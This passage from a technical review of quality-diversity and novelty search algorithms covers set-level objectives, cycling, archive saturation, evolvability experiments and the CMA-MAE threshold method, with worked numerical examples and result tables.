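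Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the score is monotone and submodular. As σ shrinks towards zero, each solution lights only its immediate surroundings, and the score approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor.

The integral is too hard to maximise directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler quantity that never exceeds it. Without its constant factor, this lower bound is the sum of all qualities minus a penalty for each pair of solutions. The penalty is

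√(f(x) · f(y)) · exp(−‖d(x) − d(y)‖² / γ²)

with γ setting how far apart two solutions must be before it fades. SQUAD starts from a fixed number of random solutions and moves them all uphill on this formula by following its gradient. To save time, it counts only penalties between near neighbours.

Here the set-level objective is also the formal objective, because a programmer specifies it and the algorithm maximizes it. The incentive for a single solution still changes during the run. For a solution on its own, one more unit of quality raises the total by one. If it has a twin with the same behaviour and quality, a small improvement in quality raises the total at only half that rate, because the penalty also grows. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis describe a typical run in which penalties are small while qualities are low, so solutions mainly improve at first and spread out more as their quality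 rises.

Unlike the Soft QD Score, its lower bound can fall when a solution is added. Suppose a collection has one solution of quality 9, and a solution of quality 1 with exactly the same behaviour is added. The Soft QD Score stays the same, because the better solution contributes the higher value everywhere in behaviour space. The bound falls from 9 to 9 + 1 − √9 = 7. The bound, which SQUAD maximises, is therefore not monotone, though it is submodular.

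In February 2026 Lin and colleagues recast the problem as one with thousands of fixed objectives. They scatter many target behaviours, for example 10,000, across the behaviour space. A solution scores well on a target if it has high quality and its behaviour is similar to the target. A much smaller set of solutions has to cover all the targets, and the set's score on each target is that of its best solution. The sum of these scores closely approximates the Soft QD Score. The targets stay fixed during a run, but the best solution for each target can change. A solution that was best for one group of targets may be overtaken there and become more useful for others.

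Lin and colleagues also try a stricter score, which depends only on the target that the collection serves worst. This score doesn't always show diminishing returns. If two distant regions are equally badly served, a solution that helps one of them adds nothing until another solution has helped the other. The reward for the same solution can therefore rise as the collection grows, even though the goal is fixed. Lin and colleagues prove diminishing returns for this score only under extra conditions.

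The experiments suggest that the result depends on how a set score is computed as well as on which score is chosen. On the circle task from the previous section, optimizing the worst-case score gave a QD score of 64, which equals the quality of the best solution, so all the solutions had apparently landed in one cell. Replacing the sharp maximum and minimum with smooth approximations raised the QD score from the lowest of any method to the highest. With an image generator, the summed score gave a QD score of about −10,700 in its sharp form and 6,300 in its smooth form, although the two forms express nearly the same goal. This is probably because the sharp form sends a gradient only to the best solution for each target, so solutions that are not the best for any target get no signal about how to improve.

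SQUAD did best in that test, scoring more than twice as high as the smooth form. On a harder version with seven behaviour dimensions, the smooth methods scored 3,080 and 2,950, while SQUAD scored 2,550. In the same version, however, SQUAD scored 151 on a measure of diversity weighted by quality, and the smooth methods scored 19 and 17. Lin and colleagues took SQUAD's figures for the image generator from the earlier paper and ran their own methods only five times each, so small differences mean little.

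Both approaches need a quality function and a descriptor with usable gradients, which many robot simulations don't provide. They show that one can pursue quality and diversity by maximising a fixed score, but this doesn't mean that novelty search does so.

### No set score has novelty as its gain

The total novelty that candidates earn on entering the archive depends on the order in which they enter, so novelty can't be the marginal contribution to a set score. The gains in MAP-Elites, by contrast, add up to the same total in any order. Suppose k = 1 and the archive contains only a robot at 0. If a robot at 1 joins and then a robot at 3, they earn 1 and 2, for a total of 3. If the robot at 3 joins first, it earns 3 and the robot at 1 then earns 1, for a total of 4. The archive goes from {0} to {0, 1, 3} both times, so a set score would have to rise by both 3 and 4 between the same two archives,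 which is impossible.

The total novelty still depends on the order of entry when k is larger. With k = 2, an archive at 0, 1 and 2, and candidates at 5 and 9, the novelty scores at entry add up to 3.5 + 5.5 = 9 if the candidate at 5 enters first, and 7.5 + 3.5 = 11 if the candidate at 9 enters first.

The reason is that candidates affect each other's novelty unequally. In the first example, adding the robot at 1 lowers the score of the robot at 3 from 3 to 2, but adding the robot at 3 leaves the score of the robot at 1 unchanged. When rewards are gains in a single set score, the two effects are always equal. For example, when candidates of fitness 7 and 6.5 compete for an empty MAP-Elites cell, whichever arrives first lowers the other's gain by 6.5. In general, a reward is the gain in some set score if and only if, for every archive and every two candidates, each lowers the other's reward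 by the same amount.

Selection often uses only the order of the novelty scores, so a fixed ranking of archives may still match it by always placing the archive with the more novel candidate higher. For k = 1, such a ranking exists. We can construct it by connecting the members of each archive with the shortest possible network of links and listing the links from shortest to longest. Of two archives of the same size, the one with the longer link at the first place where the lists differ ranks higher. For example, starting from {0, 1}, adding a robot at 3 gives links of 1 and 2, while adding one at 5 gives links of 1 and 4. The archive with the robot at 5 therefore ranks higher, which matches the novelty scores of 2 for the robot at 3 and 4 for the robot at 5.

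This works in general. Suppose one candidate is at a distance of 2 from the archive and another is further away. Whichever one joins, the list has the same links shorter than 2. The nearer candidate adds a link of exactly 2, while the list for the other candidate continues with a longer link.

Even this fails when k = 2. Suppose five robots stop on an open floor at P (0, 0), Q (23, 0), X (−4, 11), Y (−10, 0) and Z (11, 0). The table shows three archives, each with two candidates for entry.

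| Archive | Novelty of the two candidates | Ranking this requires |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, Z | Y 15.5, X 15.2 | PQYZ above PQXZ |
| P, Q, X | Z 11.5, Y 11.3 | PQXZ above PQXY |
| P, Q, Y | X 12.1, Z 11.5 | PQXY above PQYZ |

The three requirements are circular, so no fixed ranking of archives can satisfy them all. The same circularity arises at k = 15, the value used in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, if each archive also contains 13 robots at the point equally far from X, Y and Z. The usual novelty score therefore doesn't rank candidates by how the resulting archives compare on any fixed standard. Lehman and Stanley are right about this, but for a different reason from the ones they gave.

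### Farthest-first traversal and the k-centre problem

Novelty search can still serve a fixed goal approximately. With k = 1 again, an ideal search would always find the most novel behaviour that exists and add it to the archive. This procedure is called farthest-first traversal. Gonzalez (1985), in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, applied it to the k-centre problem, where k is the number of centres, not neighbours. The task is to place the centres so that the covering radius, the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre, is as small as possible. Farthest-first traversal always achieves a radius at most twice the smallest possible.

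To prove this, suppose that after five choices the covering radius is 10, so some sixth point is 10 away from all five centres. Each centre was the most distant point available when the procedure chose it, and that distance never increases, so all six points are at least 10 apart. Any placement of five centres must assign two of these six points to the same centre. Since those two are at least 10 apart, one of them is at least 5 from that centre, so no placement can achieve a radius below 5.

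This is close to what Wiegand has in mind, since a small covering radius means a good cover. But a candidate's novelty also differs from the amount by which it would reduce the covering radius. On a line from 0 to 10 with one archive member at 0, the most novel candidate is at 10. Adding it leaves a covering radius of 5, because the midpoint is 5 from both ends. A candidate at 6.7 has a lower novelty score but would leave a radius of only about 3.3. Choosing the most novel candidate is therefore worse at this step, and the factor-of-two guarantee holds only for the procedure as a whole.

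Real novelty search also differs greatly from the ideal version that the theorem covers. It chooses among offspring mutated from the current parents and averages over many neighbours, and its population can keep moving after the archive has stopped improving. The theorem makes it plausible that novelty search tends to produce good coverage, but it doesn't show that novelty search maximises coverage.

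### Exploration with a fixed goal

Some reinforcement learning methods start with a fixed goal and derive a changing reward from it. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards it collects. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. If each state has a fixed reward, the agent's average reward is a weighted sum of the shares of time it spends in each state, with the rewards as weights.

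No such fixed reward can make an agent divide its time evenly between three rooms. If one room gives more reward than the others, the best policy is to stay there. If all three give the same reward, every way of dividing the time is equally good.

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade, Singh and colleagues (2019) therefore maximise the entropy of the shares themselves, −Σ p · log p, where p is the share of time spent in a state. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. Their algorithm keeps a mixture of all the policies it has found so far. In each round, it estimates the share of time the mixture spends in each state and sets the state's reward to the slope of the entropy with respect to that share. It then finds a policy that does well under this reward and adds it to the mixture. Up to a constant, the reward for a state is −log p, so rarely visited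 states get larger rewards.

Suppose the mixture spends 70%, 20% and 10% of its time in rooms 1, 2 and 3. The rewards are then about 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, so the next policy goes to room 3 and stays there. If that policy receives a weight of one third in the new mixture, the shares become 47%, 13% and 40%, and the rewards become 0.76, 2.01 and 0.92. Room 2 now has the highest reward, and the entropy has risen from 0.80 to 0.99, out of a possible 1.10. The reward is non-stationary, because the reward for a given room changes over time, but the algorithm maximises the same function in every round.

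Zahavy, O'Donoghue, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) generalised this in *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs*. In a convex Markov decision process, the goal is to minimise a convex function of the shares, such as their negative entropy. They show that this problem is equivalent to a game between two players. One player chooses a policy to maximise reward, and the other changes the rewards in response, so the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in each round.

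Like novelty scores, these rewards drop in places the search has visited often. Unlike novelty scores measured against a permanent archive, they can also rise, as the reward for room 2 did when its share of the time fell. They also pass a continuous version of the test that novelty fails. For any goal with smooth slopes, adding a little weight to room 1 changes the reward for room 2 by as much as adding the same small weight to room 2 changes the reward for room 1. Novelty lacked this symmetry in the corridor, where the robot at 1 lowered the novelty of the robot at 3 but the robot at 3 did not lower the novelty of the robot at 1.

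## Does the target stop moving once every reachable behaviour has been found?

In a bounded space, whether the effective objective stops changing depends on how the algorithm admits solutions to the archive and on what else it counts in the reference set. A maze is bounded because its walls limit where a robot can stop. Once the search has visited the whole floor, novelty might run out and the objective might stop changing. Wiegand's archives appeared to stall even in an unbounded space.

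### The archive can fill up

The archive eventually stops growing if the behaviour space is bounded, the descriptor is fixed, and a candidate enters only when its novelty score, the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive, exceeds a fixed threshold. In a ball whose diameter equals the threshold, no two points are further apart than the threshold. Once such a ball contains k archive members, any new candidate inside it has at least k neighbours within that distance, so its score can't exceed the threshold and it can't enter. Each ball can therefore admit at most k solutions, and a finite number of these balls covers the space.

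In a corridor from 0 to 10 with k = 2 and a threshold of 2, five stretches of length 2 cover everything, and each can hold at most two robots, so the archive can hold at most ten. For a square floor 100 units wide, with Lehman and Stanley's k of 15 and initial threshold of 3.0, a grid of 48 by 48 squares covers the floor. The diagonal of each square is just under 3, so each can hold at most 15 robots, which limits the archive to 48 × 48 × 15 = 34,560. In practice the archive would fill much sooner. If its members are evenly spread, candidates away from the walls fall below the threshold at roughly 2,400 members. Algorithms that admit several candidates at once can exceed these limits, but the total is still finite.

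In *Desperately searching for something*, Bowman and Grindrod built an archive from the 65,536 possible strings of 16 binary digits. They added a string only if it differed from every string already in the archive in at least four places. The archive ended with 478 members, and the last few were the hardest to find.

If the archive is the only reference set, novelty scores stop changing once it is full, but they don't become equal. With k = 1 and a threshold of 1.9, an archive at 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10 is full. Candidates at 1.5 and 6.5 score 1.5, while candidates at 4 and 9 score 1. The search would keep preferring the first two indefinitely, only because the largest gaps happened to be left there.

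In MAP-Elites, the target stops moving in a different way. Once each reachable cell holds the best solution possible there, every candidate scores 0, so none is preferred over another.

Most versions of novelty search avoid such a standstill. Lehman and Stanley's threshold drops when new entries stop, so a full archive soon accepts members again. Fourteen cuts of 5% halve the threshold, which makes room for about four times as many members on a flat floor. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), which uses novelty search to map what unconventional computing hardware can do, also updates the threshold during the run. Its population "tends to meander around existing behaviours" until some solution exceeds the threshold. Random additions can continue indefinitely because they ignore the novelty score. So can additions under a fixed quota, such as the six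 most novel offspring of every generation, because those offspring enter however low their scores are.

Including the population in the reference set doesn't let the archive grow past its limit. Adding the population can't raise any candidate's score, so a candidate that exceeds the threshold would also exceed it against the archive alone. But the scores still change with the population, even if the archive never gains another member. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* combines a fixed threshold with a reference set of this kind, so in a bounded space its archive must fill up, but its effective objective can go on changing.

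### The uniform-sampling hypothesis

Even if the scores keep changing, the search might settle into a long-run pattern. In *Novelty search* (2019), Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx proposed that it eventually behaves like uniform random search in the behaviour space, as if it picked each final position on the maze floor with equal probability. This would be useful because an algorithm can only pick network weights, not behaviours, and random weights may leave most robots near the start. The paper describes a model of this process and checks it on one standard novelty search experiment.

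The hypothesis is based on the idea that crowding corrects itself. A region that has had more than its share of visits contains more neighbours, so its novelty falls and selection favours other regions until they catch up. If the hypothesis is right, novelty search favours one region or another at any given moment, but no region on average over a long run.

An even spread doesn't quite equalise the scores, however. Suppose the archive holds robots at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. With k = 2, a candidate at 5 scores 0.5, but one at the wall, at 0, scores 1.0 because both its nearest neighbours are on the same side. The search would visit the edges somewhat more often. As the archive grows and k stays the same, the affected strip along the walls gets thinner, so the hypothesis could still hold in the limit.

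Bowman and Grindrod object that a search with a memory should do better than random sampling. If 100 robots stop at random in 100 equal cells, about 37 cells stay empty, and an algorithm that records where earlier robots stopped can target those cells. "Random search" may therefore be a poor description of how the long-run shares become equal, though the objection doesn't contradict the idea that they do.

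### Individuals keep moving after the space is covered

Doncieux and colleagues (2020) studied what happens after novelty search has reached the boundaries. They focused on evolvability, which they define as an individual's ability to produce, through mutation, offspring that cover much of the behaviour space and do so evenly. To measure it, they made 1,000 or 5,000 extra offspring of an individual, depending on the task, and sorted them into the cells of a grid. The search never used these offspring. Reachability is the share of cells that contain at least one offspring. Uniformity is 1 when the offspring are spread equally over the cells they reach, and lower when they bunch up.

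They chose three environments with limited behaviour spaces:

- In a toy problem, two numbers between −5 and 5 determine a behaviour between −5 and 5 through a sine wave.
- In the hard maze, a two-wheeled robot with five distance sensors and two bumpers moves for 2,000 time steps, and the descriptor is its final position.
- In the third, a robot arm with two joints pushes a ball around a square arena, and the descriptor is the ball's final position.

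The toy problem shows what evolvability means. An individual's behaviour is −5 · sin(2πx₁ / (11 − 1.8x₂)), so x₂ sets the wavelength. At x₂ = −5 the wavelength is 20, and changing x₁ by 1 moves the behaviour by at most about 1.6. At x₂ = 5 the wavelength is 2, and the same change can move the behaviour from one end of its range to the other. Two individuals can therefore behave identically while one's offspring vary much more in behaviour than the other's.

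Doncieux and colleagues ran five algorithms for 1,000 generations each, with 100 runs per algorithm on the toy problem and 20 on each of the other two tasks. Two were versions of novelty search, one adding the most novel offspring to the archive and the other adding random offspring. Both add solutions in every generation without any threshold, so their archives never fill up. The third algorithm rewarded distance from the explored area, the smallest convex shape containing all behaviours found so far. The fourth selected at random, and the fifth selected for closeness to a goal or, in the arm task, for whether the ball landed in the goal.

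Both versions of novelty search reached high evolvability and kept it to the end. The population as a whole soon had offspring in practically every reachable cell, and individuals had significantly higher reachability than those under the other three algorithms (p ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰). Rewarding distance from the explored area sometimes raised reachability at first, but reachability later fell. Once individuals reached the boundary, the best way to keep a high score was to have offspring that stayed there too.

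To see whether the population was still moving, the researchers recorded each individual's age in generations and the distance between its behaviour and its parent's. Under novelty search, individuals stayed younger and landed further from their parents than under any other algorithm, even long after the space had been explored. Under the goal-based search and the search for distance from the explored area, the distances fell sharply once the algorithm had achieved its aim, and the same individuals stayed in the population for many generations. Random selection also replaced its population quickly, but offspring landed close to their parents, so the long jumps under novelty search came from selection rather than drift.

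How the archive grew also mattered. With random additions, individuals were closer to their parents than when the most novel offspring were added, and on two of the three tasks they were also older. Once an individual enters the archive, the algorithm measures novelty in its neighbourhood partly against that individual, so its advantage is short-lived. With random additions, a highly novel individual may stay out of the archive and keep its advantage for some time.

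The target can keep moving even after the archive covers the space. Suppose a corridor has archive members at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and k = 2. Candidates at 3 and 7 both score 1. If the current population has gathered at 2.5 and 3.5, the candidate at 3 scores only 0.5 and selection favours the one at 7. Once the population has moved to 6.5 and 7.5, selection favours the candidate at 3. Individuals whose offspring can move between the two areas in a single mutation keep up with these changes, so selection favours them without anyone measuring evolvability.

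Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, found a similar link in a simplified search with one parent at a time. The parent's offspring controlled a robot arm that could move a block, and the descriptor was the block's final position. They varied how strictly they selected the next parent for novelty, from always taking the most novel offspring to picking one at random. After 50 steps, stricter selection went with higher evolvability (a rank correlation of 0.71), while random choice led to a decline. They also point out that the relation between network weights and behaviour is static throughout, so the same weights always produce the same final position and only the scores change.

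### What happened when the researchers froze the reference set

Doncieux and colleagues then tested whether the changing scores were responsible. They ran novelty search with random additions for a number of generations, saved its reference set (archive and population), and replaced the population with random individuals. From then on they scored every candidate against the saved set alone, without adding to the archive or comparing candidates with the current population. In a control condition, they restarted the population in the same way but let the reference set keep changing. They ran both conditions 20 times on the maze and the arm, and left out the toy problem because even random selection reached maximum population reachability there.

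Reachability and uniformity dropped sharply in both conditions at the restart, since random individuals aren't especially evolvable. They soon recovered in the control condition but stayed low with the frozen set.

Freezing the set of saved behaviours turns novelty into an ordinary fitness function, highest in the largest gaps those behaviours leave. An individual that reaches such a gap keeps its score permanently, because neither its own presence nor that of its relatives lowers the novelty there. The algorithm always keeps the highest scorers, so the individual stays in the population unless something scores higher. Individuals no longer benefit from having widely scattered offspring.

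The experiment supports the view that a changing reference set sustains evolvability, but it doesn't show which part of the set matters. Freezing the set stopped the archive from growing and also removed the penalty for crowding within the current population. Either change could explain the low scores. A run with a frozen archive and a live population would separate the two, and would also match an algorithm whose archive has filled up under a fixed threshold.

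A recent result from outside evolutionary search is consistent with this. *PATHFINDER* (2026) describes a method that chooses the next point to measure in an experiment partly by novelty. The method covered more of the space of structures when it calculated novelty from the points measured so far than when it used a fixed set of points acquired beforehand.

### Studies with the opposite result

Doncieux and colleagues mention two studies in which novelty search led to lower evolvability than selection by fitness. Lehman and Stanley (2011) used a walking two-legged robot, and Shorten and Nitschke (2014) used mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues also cite Lehman and Stanley's study as an example of high evolvability under novelty search, so its results presumably differed between tasks.

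Their explanation is that constant movement only works if mutation can carry individuals from one novel area to another. Most small changes to a walking robot make it fall over, and in a narrow corridor most robots may crash near the start. Shorten and Nitschke's population had only 25 individuals, which may be too few for any offspring to reach another novel area. The walking study had 500, but that may still be too few for a skill that mutation destroys so easily. Under fitness selection, a good walker stays in the population until something better appears, so it has time to produce many offspring. Under novelty search, it may be replaced before any of its offspring manage to walk.

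This is consistent with their account of novelty search, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. They didn't vary population size or task fragility to test whether evolvability breaks down where they would expect. Until somebody does, the safest conclusion is that a moving target selects for individuals that can follow it when mutation can produce them.

### Does the archive prevent cycling?

Researchers commonly justify the archive by saying that it stops the search from revisiting places. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), for example, describes the archive as an optional way to avoid backtracking. But this justification must be incomplete if individuals keep returning to explored areas under novelty search with a growing archive.

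Salehi and colleagues used the two measures of cycling described earlier: the ratio of an old population's later novelty to its original novelty, and the number of times its novelty later rose above its lowest value. In a maze experiment with an archive that could hold 10,000 members, averaged over 20 runs, the ratio stayed below 1 in every generation and the count was close to zero, so old areas lost novelty and didn't regain it.

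The next experiment used a four-legged robot in a larger maze, with 16 positions along its path (32 numbers) as the descriptor. The archives could hold 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 members and took in ten per generation, so they filled after 200, 400 or 600 generations, after which each new entry replaced an old one. The novelty of earlier populations first fell and then began to rise, in one case above its original value. The average ratio was still below 1, but the count of rises was high, and larger archives did better on both measures. There were only three runs per setting, and selection also rewarded the robot for visiting three coloured areas. Still, the pattern is expected, because a novelty score against the archive can rise only if the archive loses members.

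A large archive makes novelty slow to compute, so Salehi and colleagues designed a method without one, BR-NS (Behavior Recognition based Novelty Search). It uses two small neural networks that both take the behaviour descriptor as input. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output for behaviours that the search has visited. A behaviour's novelty is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is large for behaviours unlike those the second network was trained on. The descriptor is still hand-made and fixed, but the second network's weights replace the archive as the record of past behaviour.

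In the first maze, BR-NS covered the whole floor slightly later than novelty search with an archive. Its population tended to jump from place to place, whereas with an archive it expanded outwards more steadily. Over time, every part of the floor became about equally novel, so the search hardly favoured any part over another. In the larger maze, BR-NS had lower values than the archives on both measures of cycling, although its novelty scores fluctuated as the network kept learning. The comparison is loose, because the count ignores rises below a margin that comes from a different space for each method. Computing novelty took 0.01 milliseconds per generation with BR-NS, 0.011 with the smallest archive and 0.042 with the largest.

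### When going back is useful

*Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) argues that an archive can also help a search backtrack, and that backtracking is often desirable. Some behaviours may be reachable only through a rare mutation from one area, so the search has to return to that area often enough for the mutation to occur.

They demonstrate this with a spiral of 15 turns. Every possible behaviour lies on the spiral, but the novelty score uses the usual straight-line distance. Two points on neighbouring coils therefore count as close, although they are a whole turn apart along the spiral. The inner coils are packed together, so they score as less novel than the outer end. Mutation adds to this bias because it changes the angle, and the same change of angle covers more distance further out.

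Without an archive, the search got stuck around the outer coils in 20 runs of 1,000 generations with this combination. It covered the whole spiral only when the researchers both measured distance along the curve and removed the bias from mutation. With an unlimited archive, it covered the spiral despite both biases. The population moved outwards until archive members had accumulated there, then back towards the centre, then outwards again, in swings that weakened towards zero. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 members failed because they were too small to drive the population all the way back. The search succeeded reliably only with archives of more than 1,000 members.

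The spiral is an extreme case, as Salehi and colleagues acknowledge for some of their results, because only one path connects any two points on it. In a space with more dimensions, the search could go around an obstacle. Even so, one counterexample refutes the general claim that an archive keeps the search from going back.

This is compatible with the absence of cycling in the first maze, because cycling is measured by whether an old area's novelty score rises. Selection can favour an old area again even when its score falls, as long as scores elsewhere fall by more, as happened with the candidate at 3 in the earlier table. A permanent archive can therefore stop old areas from regaining their original novelty and still send the search back to them.

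An archive isn't always necessary either. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, compared novelty search without an archive to versions that archived either the six most novel or six random individuals per generation. They used six mazes with 30 runs each and varied k from 1 to 199. With k = 5 and no archive, the share of successful runs did not differ significantly from the best result with a novelty-based archive (p = 0.91) or a random one (p = 0.09). With k = 199 and no archive, each individual's novelty was its average distance to the whole population, and performance was worse than in every other condition.

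Random archives led to more even exploration than novelty-based ones at every value of k (p < 0.001). A random sample contains many members from heavily visited regions and few from rarely visited ones, so it steers the search away from the heavily visited regions. An archive of the most novel individuals records the rare finds, and Gomes and colleagues cite an earlier argument that this may penalise areas that deserve more exploration. Success in a maze doesn't measure cycling directly, but if the archive's indispensable function were to prevent cycling, going without one should have reduced success more than it did.

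### Settled shares and changing preferences

The long-run distribution of behaviours can settle even while the behaviour that selection favours keeps changing. For example, suppose a search always goes to whichever of two rooms it has visited less. After 1,001 visits, one room has 501 and the other 500, so their shares are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other and will get closer. Yet selection now favours the second room, and after two more visits it may favour the first.

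The differences in novelty behind these preferences shrink as the archive becomes denser, but this needn't weaken selection. The algorithm of Doncieux and colleagues keeps the 100 most novel individuals, however small their lead. If the scores for two regions fall from 4 and 3 to 0.04 and 0.03, selection still favours the first region as reliably as before.

The spiral study measured something different from the maze and arm experiments, so the fading swings on the spiral need not conflict with the finding that offspring in the maze and arm experiments continued to land far from their parents. Salehi and colleagues recorded the median change in position on the spiral, counting outward moves as positive and inward moves as negative, while Doncieux and colleagues recorded each offspring's distance from its parent in any direction. If half the population jumps far outwards and the other half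 jumps equally far inwards, the median change is about zero despite the large moves.

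## Does a moving target harm the search, and can it be slowed?

The genetic algorithms in the maze experiments rank their candidates again every generation, so they retain little information that a change in the ranking could make outdated. Some other optimisers also record which directions of mutation have worked well, and this record can steer the search in the wrong direction once the ranking changes. QD researchers have studied this problem mainly with one such optimiser, the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES).

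### How CMA-ES learns where to search

CMA-ES looks for a single best solution among vectors of numbers, such as the connection weights of a network. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, which one can picture as a cloud of points that is densest at its centre. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from the cloud, 36 of them in several of the experiments below.
2. Rank them by score.
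3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better candidates, with the most weight on the best.
4. Stretch the cloud in the directions where good candidates lay, and narrow it in the others.

The algorithm also keeps a running record of how the centre has moved and uses it much as other optimisers use momentum. Only the order of the scores affects the algorithm, so doubling them all or adding 10 to each changes nothing.

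The covariance matrix describes the shape of the cloud of candidates. With 100 weights, it contains 5,050 independent numbers, too many to estimate well from one batch of 36 candidates, so the algorithm builds up its estimate over many generations. If the ranking changes during that time, the cloud may be stretched in a direction that no longer helps. MAP-Elites avoids this risk because it keeps no such estimate. It picks a random elite and adds noise of a fixed size.

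### Ranking candidates by improvement

Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, combined the two algorithms into CMA-ME. It keeps the MAP-Elites grid but draws candidates from several CMA-ES clouds, known as emitters. In the main version, an emitter ranks candidates by

f(x) − f_A(x)

where f_A(x) is the fitness of the elite in x's cell. Candidates that fill an empty cell rank ahead of all others. If a whole batch fails to improve the archive, the emitter starts again from a random elite.

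*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2023) gives an example of how a moving target can harm the search. Suppose a candidate scores 99 in a cell whose elite scores 0.3. Its improvement is 98.7, so the cloud moves towards it. In the next generation, a candidate in the same cell scores 100. This solution is better, but its improvement is only 1, so the cloud will probably move away, whereas CMA-ES alone would have moved towards it. Only the ranking of improvements matters, so the cloud moves away only if other candidates in the batch improve on their own cells by more than 1. That is likely early in a run, when most cells are empty or hold poor elites.

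CMA-ME nevertheless did well in its first tests. In one task, a solution is a list of 20 or 100 numbers, and its descriptor is two sums, one over each half of the list. A number contributes most to its sum at 5.12 and less beyond that, so the search can reach the edge of the descriptor space only by pushing all the numbers towards their limits together. Random lists mostly land near the middle. With 20 numbers and a simple fitness function, CMA-ME filled 59.5% of the cells and MAP-Elites 40.4%.

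Fontaine and colleagues also ran CMA-ME with emitters that ranked candidates by fitness alone. These used the same archive and also restarted from random elites, but their target never moved. They filled 10.0% of the cells, and their QD score was 94,009, against 501,514 for ranking by improvement. Their best solution was slightly better, though.

A third kind of emitter picked a random direction in descriptor space and ranked candidates by how far they had moved along it. It kept that direction until a batch failed to improve the archive, so its target stayed fixed for a while and then changed all at once. When searching over 20 numbers, it had a lower QD score than the emitter that ranked by improvement, which scored 438,574. With 100 numbers, it scored higher (234,482 against 190,230). This may be because CMA-ES has more to learn in a larger space and benefits more from a fixed target.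 However, the emitters also differ in other ways, such as the direction emitter ignoring fitness when it ranks candidates.

The other test used the card game Hearthstone, where each strategy was a neural network with 104 weights. The descriptor was the average number of cards in hand and the average game length. Over five runs per algorithm, the best strategies from CMA-ME won 64.1% of their games, compared with 48.6% for MAP-Elites and 43.4% for plain CMA-ES. Plain CMA-ES did worst even though it pursued only fitness, a fixed target. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that it got stuck on aggressive strategies, which win a few games early on.

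### Lowering a cell's reward gradually

Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to keep the benefits of ranking by improvement while giving the search more time in good regions. Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at a minimum value such as 0. For each new candidate, the algorithm finds the cell and calculates the improvement f − t. If this is positive, it stores the candidate in the cell and raises the threshold:

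t ← (1 − α)t + αf

The archive learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold moves towards the new score. After each batch, CMA-ES ranks the candidates by their improvements and updates its sampling distribution as usual.

Suppose α = 0.5 and five candidates in a row land in the same empty cell with a score of 100. The threshold rises from 0 to 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, so the improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. In CMA-ME, the first improvement would be 100 and the rest 0. In the earlier example, if the threshold were 0.3, the candidate with a score of 99 would raise it to 49.65, and the next candidate would gain 50.35 instead of 1. At α = 0.01, the value used in most of the experiments, the improvement halves after 69 such visits.

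A candidate can now replace one with a higher score. In the example, the threshold is 50 after the first score of 100, so a candidate that scores 60 replaces the one that scored 100. Programmers therefore keep a separate record of the best solution in each cell.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that CMA-MAE becomes CMA-ES with restarts from the archive at α = 0 and CMA-ME at α = 1. At α = 0 the thresholds never move, so ranking by f − t is the same as ranking by f. At α = 1 the threshold always equals the fitness of the current elite, and CMA-MAE matches CMA-ME if the starting threshold is low enough for empty cells to rank first and both algorithms use the same selection and restart rules. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also prove that, for the same sequence of candidates, a larger α never gives a lower threshold in any cell.

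The thresholds can only rise, so a given candidate's reward can only fall, as in MAP-Elites. But rewards fall by different amounts in different cells, so two candidates can still swap rank.

### Results at different speeds

The table shows average QD scores over 20 runs of 5.4 million candidates each. Fontaine and Nikolaidis divide the score by the number of cells, so the maximum is 100. The first task is the one with two sums, now with 100 numbers. The second differs only in that all solutions are equally fit as long as every number stays within its limits. In the third, the algorithm sets the 100 joint angles of a robot arm, the descriptor is the position of the arm's tip, and fitness is higher when the angles are similar.

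| Algorithm | Two sums | Two sums, flat fitness | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 41.6 | 47.1 | 71.4 |
| CMA-ME | 36.5 | 34.5 | 75.8 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 0 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 65.9 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 0.001 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 0.01 | 64.9 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 0.1 | 60.4 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 1 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 75.9 |

The fixed target (α = 0) did worst on every task, which fits the earlier finding that evolvability stayed low after Doncieux and colleagues froze the reference set. A target that moves at full speed (α = 1) did better, and intermediate values did best. CMA-MAE also beat both MAP-Elites and CMA-ME on two further tasks, one with a bumpier fitness function (at α = 0.01) and one with an image generator (at α = 0.1). For this comparison, Fontaine and Nikolaidis stopped CMA-ME from restarting after a batch without improvement, so that it would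 differ from CMA-MAE only in how it ranks and stores solutions.

Gradual thresholds helped less in algorithms that can calculate the gradients of the fitness and the descriptor, raising the QD score on the arm task from 75.2 to 79.3. They made no difference on the task with flat fitness, because the gradient-based method already filled every cell without them.

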